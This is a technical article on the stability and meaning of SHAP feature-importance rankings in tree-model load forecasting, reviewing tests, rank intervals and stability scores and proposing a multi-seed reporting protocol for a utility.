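SHAP values are calculated from predictions, not outcomes, so a contribution counts equally whether it moves the forecast towards the outcome or away from it. Let φ be a feature's contribution to one forecast, and let r be the outcome minus the forecast without that contribution. Adding φ changes the squared error from r² to (r − φ)², a difference of φ² − 2rφ. If r equals bφ plus noise unrelated to φ, the average change in squared error is (1 − 2b) times the average of φ².

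For a feature that always moves the forecast by 10 megawatts in one direction or the other, this gives:

| b | Mean absolute SHAP | Change in mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | +100 |

The feature improves the forecast only if the outcome moves by more than half as much as the model predicts. Its SHAP rank is the same in all three rows. This is how the pollution models could have stable rankings but useless forecasts.

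Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) show an extreme case in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*. They trained XGBoost with default settings to predict a random target from 20 unrelated random features. The best possible forecast was a constant, but the model overfitted. Mean absolute SHAP identified the features the model used, while permutation importance on test data found none of them relevant. Both results are correct because the two methods measure different things. They recommend SHAP for finding which features a model relies on, and a loss-based measure on unseen data for finding which features help it predict.

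SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, applies the Shapley formula to the loss. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, it replaces the expected prediction f(S) with

v(S) = −E[ loss( f(X_S, X′), Y ) ] + constant

where X_S holds the known features, X′ stands for random values of the others, and Y is the outcome. A feature scores well if knowing it reduces the average loss. *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes a related measure that uses the share of the target's variance that the known features can explain. That share can only grow as more features become known, so no feature gets a negative score. The expected prediction in ordinary SHAP can go up or down, and neither direction is better.

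For time series, Borup, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues (2022) introduced the performance-based Shapley value in *The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy*, which divides a model's out-of-sample loss exactly among its features. The paper also measures each feature's importance for in-sample and out-of-sample predictions, so readers can find features that change the forecasts without improving them. Borup and colleagues use simulations to study why such measures disagree, considering overfitting, structural breaks and changes in the predictors' volatility.

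Loss-based measures also have weaknesses. Permutation importance did little better than guessing in Li and colleagues' simulated data. They attribute this to the weak signal, because shuffling an informative feature does little to reduce accuracy when the model barely predicts the target. A high score also does not prove that a feature is necessary. Two identical features can share a large reduction in loss, even though retraining the model without one of them would not increase the loss.

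Neither mean absolute SHAP nor error-based importance identifies causes. Yesterday's load may have the highest mean absolute SHAP in a forecast of today's load and also reduce the error most, but correcting yesterday's meter reading would not change today's electricity use. Load on both days depends on the weather and working patterns. A real cause can also score zero. If the electricity price never changed during the training period, no tree could split on it, even though a price rise would reduce demand. The "interventional" in interventional SHAP refers to changing the model's inputs, and the model's response may not match the effect of changing the corresponding quantity in the world.

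Using more seeds or more trees does not fix these problems. An analyst can check whether a feature improves the forecast by measuring loss on held-out data as well as SHAP. Establishing whether the feature causes the outcome requires an experiment or defensible assumptions about how the data arose.

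## Checks used to judge whether a ranking can be reported

Published studies mostly check a ranking by varying the training rows rather than only the seed. Two medical studies from 2026 do this for classification in small samples, but forecasters could use the same checks.

### What studies report

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models for Predicting Functional and Pain Recovery*, predicted which of 88 patients would improve in daily activities, hip function and pain after hip fracture surgery. They ranked the features separately for each outcome. They repeated five-fold cross-validation ten times, training a random forest and an XGBoost model on each of the 50 splits. They computed TreeSHAP only for the held-out patients, then reported the mean and standard deviation of each feature's rank and the share of folds in which it reached the top five.

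The top-five rate shows variation between folds that a single ranked list would hide. For daily activities, platelet count had the fifth-best mean rank in the forest but was among the top five in only 32% of folds, so several different features evidently ranked fifth, depending on the fold. In XGBoost, platelet count was among the top five in 90% of folds.

The ranks varied for several reasons. Any two training sets shared 75% to 80% of their patients on average, and the SHAP values in each fold explained predictions for a different group of 17 or 18 patients. The forest drew new bootstrap samples every time, whereas XGBoost's results normally don't vary with the seed under its default settings. The models also predicted poorly. The forest's AUC for pain was only 0.57, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A high top-five rate for bone density therefore means that the forest kept using it, but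 is only weak evidence that bone density helps predict pain relief.

In *Intracardiac thrombus formations despite continuous oral anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation patients*, Ratajczak, Hohendanner and colleagues (2026) predicted blood clots in the heart using data on 149 patients. They compared mean absolute SHAP across five folds using Spearman correlations and interquartile ranges, and calculated 95% confidence intervals from 1,000 bootstrap resamples. The comparison across folds captures variation from changing the training rows. It is unclear from the description whether they retrained the models for each resample. If they only resampled the patients, the intervals leave out all variation from training. They approximated the forest's SHAP values by random sampling, which adds noise that TreeSHAP would have avoided.

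They conclude that three or four features clearly rank above the rest in each model, although their order may vary because their interquartile ranges overlap. Reporting a leading set without a firm order is sensible, but overlap alone doesn't show whether two features swap places. If both scores rise and fall together from fold to fold, their ranges can overlap almost completely while the order never changes. Checking for swaps requires comparing the two scores within each fold.

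### Repeatable and robust

Ratajczak and colleagues fixed the seed for their data split so that others could reproduce it, but they describe no repeats with other seeds. A fixed seed makes a ranking repeatable, but the ranking is robust only if other seeds give the same order. In the earlier example of two nearly identical features in a 100-tree forest, 31% of seeds put the weaker feature first. An analyst who fixes one of those seeds will see the wrong order on every run.

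Analysts can also abuse a free choice of seed. *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation* (Williams and Schuler, 2026) describes a hypothetical statistician who finds no effect in a drug trial, sets a new seed, finds a significant effect and submits that result. The paper calls this a form of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired answer. An analyst could likewise try seeds until one gives the desired SHAP ranking. Listing the seeds before training and reporting the results for all of them prevents this.

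Williams and Schuler call an algorithm seed-stable if its predictions for every test case x satisfy

Pr( |f_s(x) − f_s′(x)| ≥ ε ) ≤ δ

where s and s′ are two random seeds, ε is the tolerance and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. They prove that averaging enough models trained on random subsamples of the rows always achieves this for bounded predictions. With predictions between 0 and 1, a single test case and ε = δ = 0.1, 320 models are enough for any algorithm.

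Their proof covers predictions and estimates calculated from them, which can be stable even when the feature ranking is not. The definition is still useful for the gap between two SHAP scores. If the standard deviation of that gap across trees is 0.4, the gaps from two forests of T trees each will be within 0.02 of each other in 95% of cases once T reaches 2 × (1.96 × 0.4 / 0.02)², or about 3,070.

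### Confidence intervals for ranks

Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, give each feature a range of ranks. Their method starts from the absolute SHAP values of n cases and has four steps:

1. For each pair of features, subtract one feature's absolute SHAP value from the other's in every case.
2. Use a paired t-test to check whether the average difference is clearly above or below zero.
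3. Adjust the p-values for the number of tests, so that the chance of even one false ordering stays below a chosen level such as 10%. The adjustment can use Holm's method or a slower bootstrap method called Min-P.
4. Count the significant results. A feature's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of features significantly above it. Its worst is the total number of features minus the number significantly below it.

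Suppose the tests place temperature and humidity above wind, weekday and holiday, place wind above holiday, and leave the other pairs undecided:

| Feature | Features significantly above it | Features significantly below it | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0 | 3 | 1–2 |
| Humidity | 0 | 3 | 1–2 |
| Wind | 2 | 1 | 3–4 |
| Weekday | 2 | 0 | 3–5 |
| Holiday | 3 | 0 | 4–5 |

All the ranges hold at once with the chosen confidence, so an analyst can still rely on them after picking out the leading features. The features whose ranges reach the top k include the true top k with at least the same confidence. Here, two features could be first and four could be in the top three. The ranges can also represent ties that don't divide the features into separate groups. For example, the tests cannot separate weekday from wind or from holiday, yet they place wind above holiday.

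Neuhof and Benjamini use an XGBoost model of bike rentals to show why the number of cases matters. They drew 1,000 samples of 50 cases each. One ranking appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and another, with working day and month swapped, appeared in 29.1%. The ranges they calculated for each feature's true rank were narrower with 1,000 cases per sample. In simulations, these ranges contained all the true ranks almost every time, although the target was 90%, so they are wider than necessary. The 90% guarantee can fail when a few cases have extremely large SHAP values, as with a rare holiday effect.

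In this method, a feature's true rank is the one it would have if the analyst explained unlimited cases with the same trained model. Explaining more cases therefore narrows the rank ranges even when retraining with another seed would reverse the order. The method also treats the cases as independent, although consecutive hours are not independent. If the difference between two features' absolute SHAP values follows an AR(1) process with a correlation of 0.9 from one hour to the next, 1,000 hours estimate its mean about as precisely as 53 independent cases would. The t-test would then understate the standard error by a factor of more than four.

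The same calculation can be applied to retrained models if each input row holds one model's scores instead of one case's SHAP values. Neuhof and Benjamini demonstrate this with 10 and then 40 random forests, using permutation importance. They trained each forest on its own sample of 3,000 rows and scored all the forests on the same 600 cases. Training every forest on the same rows, with a different seed for each, would isolate seed variation.

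### Testing only the top of the list

Comparing every pair among thirty features takes 435 tests, and adjusting for that many makes each one harder to pass. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, avoid the adjustment by testing from the top down. Their first procedure tests whether the leading feature truly scores higher than all the others. If it passes, they test the second feature against everything below it, and so on until a test fails. The number of passes is the number of ranks they can verify. A second procedure fixes K in advance and tests whether the K highest-ranked features are truly the top K, in any order.

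The top feature usually ranks first partly by chance, so the tests account for how it was selected. When the runner-up is the feature closest to it, this is equivalent to an ordinary two-sided test between the two. Suppose three features score 30, 25 and 24, each with a standard error of 1.5. The standard error of a difference is 1.5 × √2, or 2.12. The gap between first and second is 2.36 standard errors, which exceeds 1.96, so first place is verified at the 5% level. The gap between second and third is 0.47 standard errors, so second place is not verified and the procedure stops.

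Goldwasser and Hooker used sampled Shapley values to explain single predictions from neural networks. On the German Credit dataset, they could not verify even the top feature for more than a quarter of the cases at the 5% significance level. The noise came from the explainer's sampling, and TreeSHAP has no such noise. If their tests were applied to a TreeSHAP ranking, they would account only for variation due to the choice of cases.

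The calculation assumes that the features' scores are independent. Goldwasser and Hooker found it slightly conservative in practice, but it could be too lenient for scores from different seeds. Nearly identical features split the credit between them, so one score tends to fall when the other rises. In the extreme case where only one of them gets credit in each tree, the standard deviation of the gap between their scores is 1.41 times what it would be if the scores were independent. Paired differences, as in Neuhof and Benjamini's method, account for this automatically.

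### Scores that reward stability

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, build stability into the importance score. They draw a bootstrap sample of the training rows, refit the model, compute SHAP values for the rows left out, and add up the absolute values for each feature. After many repetitions, a feature's score is

(1 − P₀) × m² / s

where P₀ is the share of runs in which its total was zero, m is the median of the nonzero totals, and s is the standard deviation of all the totals.

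A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with a median of 12 and a standard deviation of 4 scores only 36, so the feature with the larger typical effect ranks lower. This may suit a laboratory choosing genes for expensive tests, but it is less suitable for listing what drives a forecast. If the importance of the latest load varies only because SHAP credit shifts between it and its own lag, the score lowers both and may rank a weaker feature with no close substitute above them.

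Xiang and colleagues tested the score with an XGBoost classifier on 600 simulated rows and 1,000 features, ten of which were informative. With either 1,000 or 10 refits, eight of the ten informative features ranked in the top 12. An ordinary SHAP ranking from one model placed five in the top 12 according to the results table (four according to the text) and gave the strongest informative feature a score of zero. Because the comparison is between many models and one, it does not separate the benefit of the new score from the benefit of averaging.

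Ten refits take about a hundredth of the computation of 1,000, but they estimate the standard deviation with a relative error of about 24%, and this error carries over to the score. The lowest-ranked informative feature came 85th with 1,000 refits and 317th with ten. Hourly data pose a further problem because an hour left out of a bootstrap sample usually has neighbouring hours in the sample. Drawing whole weeks would reduce this overlap.

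The Feature Stability Index of Caraker and colleagues measures a feature's stability separately from its importance. It is calculated from a set of trained models, such as the one used for DASH. The index is the standard deviation of a feature's SHAP value across the models for each case, averaged over all cases and divided by the feature's consensus score. If the average standard deviation is 5 megawatts and the consensus score is 20 megawatts, the index is 0.25.

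Caraker and colleagues plot the index against importance and divide the plot at the two medians. They treat high importance combined with a high index as a sign that a feature belongs to a correlated group. However, a median split puts about half of the features on the unstable side even if all of them are very stable. The index also doesn't account for the gaps between features' importance scores. An index of 0.25 is harmless for a feature that scores 20 if the next one scores 5, but the order is much less certain if the next one scores 19. The index is therefore more useful for finding features to group than for deciding which order to report.

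### The split-count screen and the Z-test

*The Attribution Impossibility* proposes two checks for pairs of features. The cheaper one needs a single boosted model and no SHAP values. It compares p_j and p_k, the shares of trees that split on each feature:

Z_split = |p_j − p_k| / √( [p_j(1 − p_j) + p_k(1 − p_k)] / T )

T is the number of trees, reduced somewhat if successive trees depend on each other. The screen flags a pair of features as possibly unstable when Z_split is below 1.96. For example, if 60 of 100 trees use one feature and 50 use the other, Z_split is 1.43 and the pair is flagged.

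On the breast cancer data, the screen flagged 49 pairs, and 46 of them had flip rates above 10%. It caught only 27% of the pairs with flip rates that high and missed more than 120. The paper's workflow still treats single-model SHAP as reliable when the screen flags nothing, but this detection rate is too low to justify that. On two datasets with many features, only 48% to 67% of the screen's flags were correct.

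The screen also suits random forests poorly, because a fully grown regression tree has so many splits that it may use nearly every feature. The shares are then all close to 1, which leaves almost no differences for the formula to compare.

The multi-model Z-test uses the SHAP scores of M separately trained models:

Z = |average gap| / ( s / √M )

where s is the standard deviation of the gap across models. According to the paper, a Z of 1.96 or more means that the flip rate is at most about 2.5% and the ranking is stable. The flip-rate formula contradicts this. Z divided by √M estimates Δ/σ, the gap relative to its noise in a single model. With 25 models, a Z of 1.96 corresponds to a gap of only 0.39 standard deviations, so a single model gets the order wrong about 35% of the time.

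| Models | Δ/σ when Z = 1.96 | Single models with the order reversed | Z needed for a 10% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.88 | 19% | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 27% | 4.1 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 35% | 6.4 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 39% | 9.1 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 42% | 12.8 |

The 2.5% is the chance that a new average of M models reverses the order, if the true ratio equals the estimate. The test therefore supports the consensus ranking but is weak evidence about any one model's ranking. With enough models, any nonzero gap will pass the test.

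The paper's results fit this reading. The screen's detection rate implies that about 170 breast cancer pairs had flip rates above 10%, but the Z-test flagged only 47 pairs. About 120 therefore passed even though more than one model in ten reversed their order.

Three practical problems can make the test too lenient. The first is using a threshold of 1.96 with few models. With five models, the correct 5% threshold is 2.78, and using 1.96 passes 12% of pairs with no real gap. The second is testing many pairs. Among 190 pairs with no real gap, about ten would pass by chance, but Holm's method can correct for this. The third is training the models with sampling turned off, as it may be in the paper's code example. All 25 models are then identical, so s is zero and Z is infinite. The code flags nothing, and the ranking appears perfectly stable.

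### How many models to train

The ensemble-size formula, M ≥ 2.71σ²/Δ², gives the number of models, M, that must be averaged to get the right order at least 95% of the time. The constant 2.71 is the square of 1.645, the one-sided 5% point of the standard normal distribution. For the 100-tree forests in the earlier example, σ = 0.04 and Δ = 0.02, so M must be at least 2.71 × 4 = 10.8, and the analyst needs 11 forests. Their average reverses the order with probability Φ(−0.5 × √11), or 4.9%.

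Eleven forests are enough to get the order right, but usually too few for that order to pass the Z-test. For a two-in-three chance of passing, the analyst needs about 5.7σ²/Δ² models, or 23 forests in this example.

The paper suggests estimating σ and Δ from five models, which is risky for close pairs. With σ = 0.04, the average gap from five forests has a standard error of 0.018, nearly as large as the true gap. An estimate one standard error too high would lead to a requirement of 4 forests, while one that is too low by the same amount would lead to nearly 1,000. A five-model pilot can show that a pair is clearly separated, but for a close pair it can show little more than that the gap may be small.

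The available checks differ in what they cover and how much they cost:

| Check | What varies | What stays fixed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated folds | Training rows and usually the explained cases | Model settings | One model per fold |
| Rank intervals across cases | Explained cases | The trained model | One model. With Holm's method, the tests take about a tenth of TreeSHAP's running time |
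| Tests of the top ranks | Explained cases, or the explainer's random draws | The trained model | One model |
| RoSHAP | Training rows, left-out cases and any randomness in fitting | Model settings | 10 to 1,000 models |
| Feature Stability Index | Whatever differs between the models | Explained cases | A set of trained models |
| Split-count screen | Nothing | The trained model | One boosted model, without SHAP |
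| Multi-model Z-test | Seeds, and rows if the analyst changes them | Explained cases and settings | 5 to 25 models or more |

Training and explaining many models both take time. In simulations by Caraker and colleagues, the usual single best model took 43.5 seconds, while an average over 30 seeds took 233.5 seconds.

### A protocol for a forest with several targets

No single check covers seeds, training periods and targets, but an analyst can combine several. Suppose a utility forecasts hourly load in two regions, North and South, with one joint forest. Before training, the analyst divides each target by its standard deviation, lists the seeds, and fixes the background table. The analyst also sets aside the last three months as the cases to explain. The protocol then has six steps:

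1. Raise the tree count. A pilot with 100-tree forests gives a gap of 0.02 between the latest load and its five-hour mean, with a standard deviation of 0.04 across seeds. Using 1,000 trees reduces the standard deviation to about 0.013.
2. Repeat the seeds on fixed data. The analyst trains 20 forests on the same rows and saves every feature's SHAP values for both targets.
3. Repeat over time-ordered folds. The analyst ends the training data at four earlier dates, trains five forests for each, and explains the same three months. Averaging over seeds within each training window prevents seed noise from looking like a change over time.
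4. Rank each target separately, using a seeds-by-targets table.
5. Score correlated features as a group as well as individually.
6. Report a tie when the gap is too small to matter. Here the analyst has decided in advance to ignore gaps below 0.03 standard deviations of the target.

The procedure takes 40 forests, and both targets come from the same ones. Invented results for four comparisons show how the steps work together:

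| Comparison | Target | Average gap | Seeds with this order | Training windows with this order | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest load over five-hour mean | North | 0.02 | 19 of 20 | 3 of 5 | Tie |
| Recent load group over temperature | North | 0.35 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 5 | Recent load first |
| Temperature over recent load group | South | 0.10 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 5 | Temperature first |
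| Temperature over humidity | North | 0.06 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 5 | Order depends on the training period |

With a Z of 6.9, the first pair would easily pass the Z-test, but the gap is too small to matter and the order changes with the training window. The last pair would look completely stable to someone who changed only the seed. Five overlapping windows are too few for a formal test, so the analyst reports the count instead.

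To score a group, the analyst adds its members' signed SHAP values in each case, takes the absolute value, and then averages over cases:

I_g = (1/n) Σ_i | Σ_{j∈g} φ_ij |

Credit that shifts between the latest load and its five-hour mean cancels out when the group members' signed SHAP values are summed before taking the absolute value. Adding the members' separate mean absolute scores would exaggerate the group's effect whenever one member raises the forecast and another lowers it. The group score can still differ from a Shapley calculation that treats the whole group as one player, because features outside the group share the credit for any interactions.

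*The Attribution Impossibility* suggests grouping features with an absolute correlation above 0.5. In an AR(1) series where successive hourly values have a correlation of 0.9, this threshold groups each value with the six before it. These overlapping groups could merge until they include most of the features. A fixed threshold might also put load and temperature in one group. The analyst should combine the threshold with knowledge of what each feature measures, and choose the groups before seeing any SHAP scores.

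A failed significance test is not enough to report a tie, because the analyst may have trained too few models. If the confidence interval for the gap between two features lies entirely between −0.03 and 0.03, the features are tied for practical purposes. If it lies entirely above 0.03 or below −0.03, the consensus order is clear for that training period. Otherwise, the comparison is unresolved and more seeds are needed.

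For a correlated group, the paper recommends reporting the total importance, the estimated flip rate within the group, and a statement that the members are interchangeable. That statement is too strong, because two features can have equal SHAP scores while each contains information that the other lacks. The analyst can check whether they are interchangeable by retraining the model without one of them and measuring the forecast error.

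### Whether a consensus describes the deployed model

A consensus ranking averages over many models, but the utility may run only one. Suppose the deployed model relies mainly on dew point while most of the others rely on temperature. A consensus ranking that ties the two features would not show that a faulty dew-point sensor could badly affect this model's forecasts. To audit the deployed model or explain one of its forecasts, the analyst should use that model's SHAP values, even if another seed would have given different ones.

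With a random forest, the utility can avoid the conflict by pooling the trees. Twenty forests of 1,000 trees form one forest of 20,000, whose predictions are the average of theirs. With a common background table, its signed SHAP values are also the average of theirs. If the analyst averages the signed values before taking absolute values, the consensus ranking is exactly the pooled forest's ranking. Averaging the forests' separate mean absolute scores can give a different ranking. The utility can deploy the pooled forest, but it needs about 20 times the memory and prediction time of a single 1,000-tree forest.

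Paillard and colleagues (2025) argue for explaining one large ensemble instead of combining explanations from several models. Caraker and colleagues cite this argument but reject it based on evidence from long boosted sequences. That evidence does not apply to forests, where the two approaches are equivalent.

A utility could also deploy the average of several boosted models. If it prefers to run only one, it can publish the consensus ranking to show which features models trained on these data usually rely on, and keep the deployed model's own ranking for audits. A utility that retrains every month has another reason to do this, since each new model replaces the one the previous audit described.
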